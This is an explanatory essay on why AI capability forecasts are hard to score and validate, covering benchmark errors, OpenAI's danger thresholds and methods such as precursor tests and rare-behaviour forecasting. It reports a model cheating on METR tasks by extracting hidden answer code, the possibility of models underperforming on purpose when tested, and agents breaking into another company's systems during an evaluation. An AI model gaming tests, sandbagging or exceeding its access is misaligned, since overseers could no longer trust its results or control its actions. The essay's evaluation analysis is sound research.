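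He said the essay's success should make people trust *AI 2027* somewhat more but not settle the matter. The newer scenario is easier to get right in that it covers fewer years, but harder in that it includes more technological changes. It is the fairer test of his skill because readers had already singled him out when it appeared. By his own group's grading, events so far have followed its general direction at between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the predicted speed. The years in which it departs most from other people's forecasts have not been graded yet.

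## Why do so many capability forecasts fail to yield a usable score?

A forecast with a clear deadline and a written resolution rule can still go unscored, or get a score that depends on a single disputable ruling. Most of the common problems came up in the AI Digest survey for 2025, and its organisers recorded how they handled them.

### A risk category disappears

The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion from "medium" to "high" by the end of 2025, and the median respondent gave this a 40% chance. The question depended on the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tracks and how it rates them. The original version tracked persuasion. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. OpenAI announced that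 it would instead deal with persuasion through measures such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and investigating misuse. The survey's organisers voided the question because there was no longer a persuasion rating to check.

It was still unclear whether the models were becoming more persuasive. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet laws in California and the EU, lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk. But it defines severity tiers only for the other three risks it covers, so it cannot replace the old rating.

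The same change almost removed the survey's question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. In May 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) wrote in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they expected to mark it as ambiguous because the new framework tracked these dangers differently. The organisers later resolved it "yes" because, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard for helping people who have basic training. That ruling worsened the median forecasts' average Brier score on the risk questions from 0.14 to 0.26.

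### Incomplete tests and mismatched starting points

Forecasters also predicted the best average score on the seven machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench. The organisers settled the question at 1.13, very close to the median forecast of 1.1, but the result came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the tasks. The model's average across all seven would have been 0.95 if it had scored 0.5 on each missing task, and 1.16 if it had scored 1.25 on each. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, but nobody had tested them. The forecast may therefore have been too high, too low or almost exact.

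AI Digest's ruling also settled *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, a market on the same question at Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money. Traders bet on intervals such as 0.8 to 1.0 and 1.0 to 1.2, so poor results on the two missing tasks could have changed which traders won. An analyst who treated the survey and the market as two tests of forecasting would count one ruling twice.

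OSWorld, the benchmark of simple computer tasks, changed while the forecasts were running. Its maintainers update it continuously, and Epoch AI reports that a July 2025 update altered most of the tasks. About a tenth of the tasks also rely on live data from the web. The outcome changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI first published it, which raised the median forecast's error from about 6 percentage points to 13.

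Other benchmarks had starting values that didn't match the way the organisers measured the outcome. For FrontierMath, the survey gave respondents o3's score from OpenAI's own tests but used Epoch AI's tests for the result, and o3's best score on those was lower. For SWE-bench Verified, Binksmith and colleagues explain that o3's 71.7% was its best of five attempts at each problem, while their rule allowed only one. They also gave respondents a Cybench score without knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured a higher one.

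| Benchmark | Survey's starting value | More comparable value | Outcome | Rise from survey's value | Rise from comparable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 18.7% | 40.7% | 17 points | 22 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | about 62% | 80.9% | 9 points | 19 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 82% | 47 points | 37 points |

These differences affect what we can infer about the forecaster from an error, though not the distance between the forecast and the final score. Part of the underestimate on Cybench came from out-of-date information. On SWE-bench Verified, where respondents seemed to have expected too much progress, scores measured by a consistent rule rose twice as much as they did in the survey's figures.

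### When the benchmark is wrong

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. It released the corrected version a month later. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Backlist, which collects posts about AI, reports in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

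Because of these errors, the survey's median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, apparently one of its best, is weaker evidence that the respondents had judged AI's mathematical ability correctly. They predicted the published score almost exactly, but that score probably understated what the models could do. If every correct answer to a third of the problems had been marked wrong, a model that scored 40.7% overall would have solved about 61% of the remaining problems.

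Correcting a benchmark also makes its new scores not directly comparable with its old ones. In this example, scores on the old version could never have passed 67%, so a curve that assumed a maximum of 100% would eventually have predicted scores that were too high. Joining the old scores to the new ones would then show an apparent jump in progress in June 2026 that came partly from better answer keys. Rescoring earlier models on the new version avoids this problem, and Backlist reports that Epoch AI has done so for some of them.

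Rescoring doesn't fix questions that people have already asked. In December 2025 a Manifold user set up bets on whether FrontierMath scores would pass various levels in 2026, with the top score on Epoch AI's leaderboard settling them. The leaderboard then switched to different problems. The user had promised to resolve ambiguities by best judgement, but traders who had bet on the basis of slow progress on the old problems could reasonably object to a ruling based on the new ones.

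SWE-bench Verified had worse flaws. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's researchers had examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below both the 88% that the AI Digest respondents expected by the end of 2025 and the 85% that *AI 2027* predicted for mid-2025.

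The AI Futures Project had called progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow, and the audit suggests that some of the slowness came from faulty tests. But 84% was not a strict limit, because Epoch AI had found that models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, so at least a few of the faulty ones must have been passable. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would have raised their scores. Since nobody knows exactly how much the faulty tests lowered scores or how much the prior exposure raised them, we can't tell whether the forecasters overestimated AI progress or only how well the benchmark would measure it.

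### Three time horizons for one model

Even a new measurement on an intact test can leave a forecasting question unresolved. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

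| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving such attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

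Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* shows how much such a choice could matter to a forecaster. Traders bet on whether the longest horizon would exceed each of 18 thresholds between 6 and 50 hours. At one point they put the chance of exceeding 12 hours at 86% and the chance of exceeding 50 hours at 5%. If GPT-5.6 Sol's result alone settled the market, their prices at that point would get an average Brier score of 0.20 for a horizon of 11.3 hours and 0.34 for a horizon of 71 hours. The second score is worse than they would get by answering 50% every time. The results would suggest that the traders had expected too long a horizon in the first case and too short a one in the second.

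AI Digest's survey for 2026 includes a question on the doubling time of METR's time horizons, and Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* takes its rules from the survey. If METR replaces its tasks with a clear successor of comparable difficulty, the new tasks will determine the answer. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes the final decision, including whether to count models that METR tests after the year ends. He had the same role in 2025, when he also chose the scoring method, and the AI Futures Project reports that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. He therefore can't claim a good rank, but his rulings could still support or undermine his published views about AI progress.

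### What the public record contains

These cases could be exceptions. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines whether public data can support forecasts more generally. Costa collected records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, along with 12 benchmark versions and 144 events such as releases, results and corrections. He had planned to forecast capability milestones from training compute, but too few systems had the necessary data.

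| | METR time horizon available | No METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute available | 7 systems | 36 systems |
| Training compute missing | 19 systems | 0 systems |

All 35 open-weight systems in the sample, which anyone can download, have a compute estimate but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a time horizon, but 19, including all those from 2026, have no compute figure. A forecaster who wants to relate compute to time horizons can therefore use only seven systems, none of them from 2026. She also can't treat the missing compute figures as random, because disclosure depends on the company and the year.

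The results come from few sources as well. Of 71 quantitative events, mostly benchmark results, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme, and only six appeared in peer-reviewed publications. Costa measured this concentration by adding the squares of each source's share of the events, which gave 0.542. The reciprocal, 1.85, is the number of equally large sources that would be just as concentrated, so the 16 sources in the record are about as diverse as two equal ones. Any unnoticed bias in METR's tasks would affect most of the results.

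Costa also tested whether METR's scale stayed the same when it moved from its first set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, to version 1.1. He fitted a line to seven models that METR had measured on both:

log₂(horizon on 1.1) = α + β log₂(horizon on 1.0)

If the slope β is 1, switching to the new tasks multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Costa estimated β at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a doubling on the old tasks corresponds to growth by a factor of 2^1.206, or about 2.3, on the new ones. For the same models, a horizon that doubled every six months on the old tasks would therefore double about every five months on the new ones.

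Seven models are too few to measure such a distortion precisely. The interval barely excludes 1, and when Costa left out one model at a time, the slope ranged from 1.126 to 1.275. He calculated that comparisons this small have an 80% chance of detecting a distortion only if it is at least about 25%. To detect a 10% distortion, researchers would need about 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. The lower figure comes from a comparison of MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, and the higher one from METR's tasks.

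The answer can also depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. In the MMLU comparison, which covered six models, Costa found a slope of 1.31 using plain percentages but 0.98 using the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A rise from 80% to 90% is twice as large as one from 90% to 95% in percentage points, but the two are nearly equal in log odds. An analyst therefore has to choose a scale before saying whether progress on the new test is faster.

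Costa's audit is a single-author preprint, and he chose the systems partly because they had the records he needed. He says the sample is selected, not a census, and names four systems that it omits. The 73% figure partly reflects his decision to build the analysis around METR's measurements, so it doesn't mean that METR produces three-quarters of all AI evaluation. His fitted lines also treat the old scores as exact, which usually makes a slope look flatter than it is. His most secure finding is the shortage of public compute figures for recent closed models, although the developers know those figures and could still use them to forecast privately.

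### Human-level AI and the validation problem

Forecasts of human-level AI have the most basic problem, which is that the event hasn't happened. Interim scores are possible, but they favour whoever expects the event latest. Suppose one forecaster gave a 20% chance to human-level AI arriving by the end of last year and another gave 2%. It didn't arrive, so their log scores are −0.22 and −0.02. The second forecaster will stay ahead every year until human-level AI arrives, and may then lose far more than she gained in all the earlier years. Interim scores can count against people who were confident of early dates, but they can't show that people who expect late dates are right.

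Sarma and colleagues discuss the lack of usable scores as part of a wider validation problem in their RAND report, which language models largely drafted under human review. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. They also find no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh AI researchers, who know the field, against practised forecasters, who know how to estimate probabilities. The persuasion tournament provides some evidence on short-range questions, but none on the arrival of human-level AI.

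One person or a small team usually builds the models that produce AGI dates, and Sarma and colleagues found no systematic effort by outsiders to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or try other assumptions. Competing groups do this routinely in climate science and economics. Some inputs, such as the computing power of the human brain, are uncertain by orders of magnitude, so two people can run the same model and get very different dates. Sarma and colleagues therefore rate specific predicted years as a weak signal and trends in computing power as a strong one. These ratings are judgements about how consistent each kind of evidence is, not measurements of past accuracy.

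The companies whose progress forecasters want to predict also influence the tests. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only when OpenAI announced o3's score. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard, not the version it released. A forecaster who correctly predicted either result may have been predicting the company's effort to do well on the test as much as the ability of its models.

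### Forecasts that never enter the record

Developers know more than anyone else about their next models, but they rarely publish forecasts that an outsider could score. OpenAI came close in early 2025, when it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to cross this threshold in the near future (quoted in Binksmith and colleagues' update). The warning was useful, but it can't contribute to a track record because it gave no date or probability. It could have been counted as correct whether the models crossed the threshold in three months or in eighteen.

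Forecasters who do take part can often choose their questions. Every question in the AI Digest survey was optional. According to Epoch AI, 380 people forecast RE-Bench and only 317 forecast revenue, which the median respondent underestimated by almost half. The revenue question came near the end, so some respondents may have lost patience. But choice can distort scores even when everyone is honest, because a forecaster who answers only the easy questions gets a better average Brier score without being more skilled.

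Many respondents also gave a single number without a range. On RE-Bench, only 149 of the 380 added a valid 80% interval. For the rest, we can measure how far the forecast was from the result but not whether the respondent was overconfident, which a developer also needs to know when deciding how much safety margin to leave.

A forecast can also change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the growth of computer chips and became a target that companies planned around. Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. Forecasts of rapid AI progress may similarly attract money and staff that speed it up. A forecast of danger can have the opposite effect. If a developer hears that its next model has a 70% chance of crossing a threshold and decides not to train it, the forecast will look wrong because the developer acted on it.

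One remedy is to make the forecast conditional, for example by giving the probability that the model crosses the threshold if the developer trains it as planned. A change of plan then doesn't count as a bad forecast, but fewer forecasts get scored. If developers follow the stated plan only half the time, half of the forecasts will never resolve.

### Which problems are cheap to fix?

Better question writing would solve several of these problems with almost no extra work. The persuasion question needed one more sentence, such as "If OpenAI drops the category, three named judges will apply the old definition." A benchmark question should specify the version, the evaluator, the number of attempts and what happens if some tasks are missing. Costa recommends recording most of these details with every dated forecast, along with a plan for testing the method on past data. Surveys could ask for a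 range by default and compare forecasters only on questions they all answered. Organisers could appoint someone with no published forecasts to make the rulings. Where a ruling is debatable, as with METR's three horizons, they could publish the score under each option.

Developers could confidentially give their forecasts to a regulator or another outside body, then publish them once the outcome is known. This would protect their plans and still create a record. The same body could hold training-compute figures. Neither step requires new research, but companies would have to agree to them, and a company whose forecasts turned out badly would have a reason to stop submitting them.

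Keeping a scale consistent takes more effort. Someone has to run old models on new tests, or new models on old ones, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion requires doing this for two or three dozen systems. Extending METR's scale takes even more effort, because people have to attempt the tasks to establish how long they take. Even if only one person attempted each task, a hundred tasks of 40 hours each would need 4,000 hours of skilled work, about two years for one full-time person. A second organisation measuring time horizons independently would have to repeat much of that work.

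## Are there enough model generations to test forecasts before capabilities become dangerous?

Even if developers recorded every forecast and every question resolved cleanly, they might run out of models to test the forecasts on. The argument has four steps:

1. A developer should trust a forecasting method only after it has passed many independent tests.
2. Each model generation provides roughly one independent test, because a strong model tends to score well on everything at once.
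3. Only a few generations separate models that are too weak to be dangerous from models that are dangerous.
4. The developer therefore needs the forecast for the first dangerous model before the method has passed enough tests.

How many tests are enough depends on how many misses the developer can accept. Suppose a method gives a range for each new model's ability, and the results for n independent generations all fall inside the range. If the method's true miss rate is f, it gets through n generations without a miss with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the record leaves plausible:

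f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After four successes, f is 53%, so a method that misses half the time could have produced the same record. After eight, f is 31%, and the developer would need 59 successes to bring it down to 5%.

This calculation assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, which may not be true of the first model beyond a danger threshold. Its new ability may depend on a skill that no earlier model had, so the earlier tests did not cover it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, also point out that a model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might do badly on purpose. Forecasters who had correctly predicted the scores of ten weaker models might then predict the eleventh model's score correctly but underestimate its ability.

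A developer can plan with an unproven method by leaving a wide margin. In the earlier time-horizon example, the horizon doubled on average at each of five steps, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. For the next step, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a 95% band of ±2.78 × 0.5 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 1.5 doublings either way. The central forecast is twice the current horizon, but the developer would prepare safeguards for the top of that band, which is almost six times the current horizon. The safeguards would often be stronger than necessary, but nobody would have to show that the method can distinguish 60% from 70%. This works only if the trend continues and the developer knows roughly which horizon is dangerous.

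### Two generations or fourteen?

The third step of the argument depends on what counts as a generation. That definition determines how many generations passed between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and Astra, which OpenAI gave its highest danger rating in September 2026.

If a generation is a tenfold increase in training compute, there were very few generations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The figure for Astra is a guess, but anything from 10^26 to 10^28 operations would put it 0.7 to 2.7 tenfold steps above GPT-4. Starting from GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23 operations, adds 1.8 steps. A forecaster needs at least two models to fit a trend and a third to test it, so even the longer series allows only one to three tests.

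There were far more generations if each new leader on an index that combines many benchmarks counts as one, because several companies compete for the lead and a small improvement is enough to take it. If the lead changed every three months on average, there were about 14 new leaders in those 42 months, and 14 successes would lower the plausible miss rate to 19%.

But many of those tests would be too easy. A developer that needs a year to build a safeguard can't rely on a forecast made three months ahead. It needs forecasts made a year ahead, and 42 months contain only three and a half separate years, however often the lead changes. Forecasts for overlapping years add some information, but a single surprise in the shared months affects them all. The index is therefore useful mainly to developers that can respond within weeks.

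Loss provides another way to count generations. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should publish their models' loss so that the industry can compare progress and agree on safety standards. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation set and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 counts as one generation, the mathematics model was about two generations beyond GPT-4.

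Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers the loss to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But developers still can't tell from the loss what to prepare for. Pachocki said that it had not been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Free Press Journal reports that he expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

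### The thresholds that OpenAI declared

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

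| Date | Model | OpenAI's declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Critical in cybersecurity not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical in cybersecurity |

The two High ratings don't establish that the models had the abilities. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way. The safety report for the February model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, has a similar statement about cybersecurity. OpenAI applied the safeguards because it could not rule the abilities out.

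The Critical rating rests on stronger evidence. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra built a chain of attacks that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. It also scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

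Even so, some experts thought OpenAI might have reached the Critical level in July, when its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. OpenAI kept its existing models at High. A forecast that the threshold would be reached in July could therefore be right or wrong depending on who judges it.

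### Did anyone give a probability beforehand?

OpenAI warned the public before both High ratings but gave no probabilities. It warned about biology in June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent. In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card*, from November 2025, OpenAI said it expected its models to cross the High level in cybersecurity "in the near future". The following month it said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

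Outsiders did publish probabilities, and the largest such forecast for biology was the AI Digest survey's, at 30%. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) asked the same question, and in early July 2025 nine forecasters there put the chance at 40%. That was after OpenAI's warning and only days before the High rating, so the warning had not persuaded them that the rating was likely by the end of the year.

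Traders on Manifold bet on a related question, *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*. In July 2025 they gave a combined 24% to the two biological, chemical or nuclear thresholds, 23% to AI self-improvement, a combined 19% to the two cybersecurity thresholds and 19% to persuasion. Biology came first if OpenAI's precautionary rating counts, but the market was about which threshold a model would actually reach under the 2023 definitions, so that rating doesn't settle it.

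Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025) has dates from only one forecaster, who expected High on 20 April 2026 and Critical on 23 April 2027. High came two and a half months earlier than forecast and Critical nearly eight months earlier, so the gap between them was seven months instead of the expected year. We can't learn much about forecasting skill from one person's two dates, especially since a strict judge might not count the February rating of High as a report that a model had "achieved" the level.

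A better test may come from Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these self-improvement risk levels* (2025). In late 2025, 45 forecasters expected OpenAI to report a High risk level for AI self-improvement in December 2028 and a Critical level in September 2031. That gap of almost three years would be far longer than the gap between the same levels in cybersecurity. OpenAI's own rating will resolve this question, as it resolved the one in the survey.

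### Can tests on one model warn about the next?

Developers hope for a warning from precursors, which are easier abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. If a model fails at the precursor, the developer assumes that the next, somewhat stronger model will be safe to train. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that this assumption is unjustified and that evaluations can't reliably forecast what future models will do. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor so closely that it arrives before the next scheduled test. The two may also appear together, for example if one improvement in training or software tools produces both.

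The first of these problems is easy to quantify. Suppose the developer tests a model each time effective compute has grown by a factor of s, and the dangerous ability appears at g times the effective compute of the precursor. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests on a logarithmic scale, and g is smaller than s, the chance that a test falls in the gap is

log g / log s

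If a developer tests at every fourfold increase and the gap is a factor of two, it gets a warning half the time. More frequent tests would solve this, unless a better training method moves a model across the whole gap at once.

Tests can also miss an existing precursor. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of flaw. With better software tools, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. If a developer had used the 5% figure to estimate how far away a dangerous model was, the estimate would have been badly wrong even with no new model.

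Their claim that precursors may not come first is less convincing when the precursor is a necessary part of the dangerous task. To break into a browser by exploiting a flaw it has found, a model needs to be able to find flaws. That ability therefore can't appear later than the ability to carry out the complete attack, though both can appear at the same time. It is harder to predict how much time will pass between the two, because success on a long task can rise quickly once each step becomes reliable.

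OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings allow a rough test of the argument. Axios reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then expected its models to reach the High rating soon, and one did in February. In this case, OpenAI had about three months' warning from tests on an earlier model. High also came before Critical, as the framework assumes.

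The warning for Critical was much shorter. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company evaluated Astra over a few days and concluded that it could not rule out Critical. This was 25 days before it confirmed the rating, and the model already existed. OpenAI had known since February that it might have passed High, but its published warnings did not give a date for Critical.

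This record supports a weaker claim than Barnett and Thiergart's. From tests on earlier models, OpenAI could tell which danger was approaching but not how soon. Even the successful warnings are modest evidence, because OpenAI both issued them and decided when to declare High, and it declared High without proof that the models had reached it.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that late detection matters less for misuse, since a developer can test a finished model thoroughly and decide not to release it. Late detection matters more for a model that might cause harm on its own during training or testing. The July break-in, for example, happened during a test. A developer needs to forecast that kind of risk before the model exists.

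### Small models and unfinished ones

To get more tests, a developer can train a series of small models with the same method, predict the largest model's performance from the others and compare the prediction with the result. OpenAI used this approach to forecast GPT-4's coding ability. Each series counts as roughly one test, because its models share the same data and training method, but a developer can repeat the exercise with different methods. Training runs of 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations with each of five methods would provide five tests. Together they would take about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of a training run of 10^27 operations.

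This adds independent evidence about the next generation, because it shows how often predictions stay accurate when the method changes, as it usually does with each new model. Small models, however, lack the most dangerous abilities altogether. If no model in the series completes an attack, the developer can test forecasts of easier skills, but has to assume that the same forecasting approach works for attacks. The five methods also can't include one that hasn't been invented yet.

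Checkpoints are copies of a model that the developer saves during training. A developer can use checkpoints from the first tenth of a run to forecast the finished model's abilities, then find out within weeks or months whether the forecast was right. If the forecast abilities look dangerous, the developer still has time to pause training. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. It announced that, because of concerning evaluation results for its model Astra, it had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules.

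Checkpoints add little independent evidence because they all come from the same training run. If the forecasting errors for ten checkpoints have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the ten are equivalent to only 10/(1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 1.1, independent tests. Early checkpoints also come before the reinforcement learning that gives many models their skill with tools, so a forecast that is right about the rest of the run can still be wrong about the finished model.

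### Backtests and knowledge of the future

A researcher can run a backtest in an afternoon, and she can run thousands if language models make the forecasts. For example, she can ask a model whose training data end in 2023 what AI systems will be able to do in 2025. If it does well on hundreds of such questions without having had access to the answers, she has some reason to trust its forecasts for 2028.

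Paleka and colleagues found several ways that later knowledge leaks in. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another gave away their own answers, like the question about alien life from the visitor from 2035. Other researchers write questions from later news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. On one such dataset, even weak classifiers used shortcuts to answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

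Search engines are another source of leaks. Paleka and colleagues searched pages from before 2020 for "jan 6" and got mostly results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. The search engine had used later data to rank the old pages. A language model can also copy human forecasts. People had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, so a model that gives a good answer may just be repeating the market price.

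Researchers can reduce these problems by using only questions that could be checked by now whatever the answer, and by treating a model's release date as its knowledge cutoff, but they can't add more past generations. Suppose 20 worthless methods each have an even chance of passing on any one generation. The chance that at least one passes all four past generations is 1 − (1 − 0.5^4)^20, or about 72%. A backtest is useful for rejecting methods that would have failed before, but it adds no independent evidence about the next generation, because every method is tested on the same few past generations.

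### Checks that need no outcome

Researchers can check related forecasts for contradictions right away, even on questions that won't resolve for decades, because the forecasts have to obey the rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a model will reach High in self-improvement by 2028, and a 50% chance that one will reach Critical by then if one reaches High. She should then give a 20% chance of a model reaching Critical by 2028. If she says 30%, she has to change at least one of the three numbers.

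Inconsistent forecasts always score worse than some consistent alternative. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to an event and also 60% to its not happening. Whatever happens, one Brier score is 0.16 and the other is 0.36, for a total of 0.52. Answering 50% to both would have given 0.50, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. In the 2016 survey, researchers' answers about a top-forty song changed with the wording, and this conflict was visible without waiting ten years. Checking for consistency can expose careless forecasts, but it provides no evidence about what the next model will do, because a forecaster can be consistent and still wrong about everything.

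Researchers can also score people on how well they predict other people's forecasts. A participant might guess the median answer that a separate group of skilled forecasters will give to a question about 2050. She gets her score as soon as the group has answered. If she expects the group to think carefully and have much the same evidence as she does, her best guess of their median will be close to her own estimate.

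A forecaster scored this way also gets full marks for correctly predicting the group's mistake. Someone who had guessed in 2022 that the superforecasters would put the chance of Olympiad gold at 2.3% would have scored perfectly, although the event happened. The method gives people a reason to work hard on distant questions, but it can't show whether the group is right, so it too adds no independent evidence about the next generation of models.

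### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A developer might test a model with a thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. If the model gives dangerous help once in a million requests, the test will probably miss it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict such failures.

For each request, they estimate the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even when the model refuses every time in the test, because one request may have a chance of one in a billion and another one in a thousand. They then look at how the worst request gets worse as the number of requests grows. If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, their formula is

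−log Q(n) = k/n^c

where k and c are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-100-million chance of producing dangerous help, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, it reaches −4.5 at 10,000 requests, −3.4 at 100,000 and −2.5 at a million. The worst request in a million would then produce dangerous help about once in 340 tries, but a developer who had tested only 1,000 requests would have seen no dangerous help.

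Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and their forecasts covered up to three orders of magnitude more requests than the tests. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of settings, the figure was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both of those figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, which matters because underestimates make a model look safer than it is.

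Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* also predicted how likely models answering multiple-choice questions were to choose actions such as seeking power. Its predictions had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

The formula assumes that users send the same kinds of requests as the testers did, which will not hold for attackers who learn from their failures. More importantly, each forecast covers only one model, so thousands of accurate forecasts for that model would provide almost no evidence about its successor's abilities. The method can give a developer better evidence between training and release, which helps prevent misuse but comes too late to prevent harm during training.

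### Pooling forecasts from several developers

Combining the records of different companies is a less technical way to get more independent tests. If five developers each forecast their own next model and an outside body collects the results, every generation provides five tests. If the companies' errors have a correlation of 0.3, those five tests are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 2.3, independent tests. Four generations would then provide about nine, just above the eight needed to detect forecasts that are consistently one standard deviation too low.

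The companies' errors may be more correlated than that, since they hire from one another and quickly adopt the same methods. At a correlation of 0.7, four generations from all five companies would provide only about as much evidence as five independent tests. Pooling would still add new models to the record, which neither a backtest nor a consistency check can do, and it would cost far less than training more models. It would help most with consistent errors, such as repeatedly expecting progress too late, and least with errors caused by a new method that all five companies adopt in the same year.

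## How far does a wrong rate of algorithmic progress throw a forecast off?

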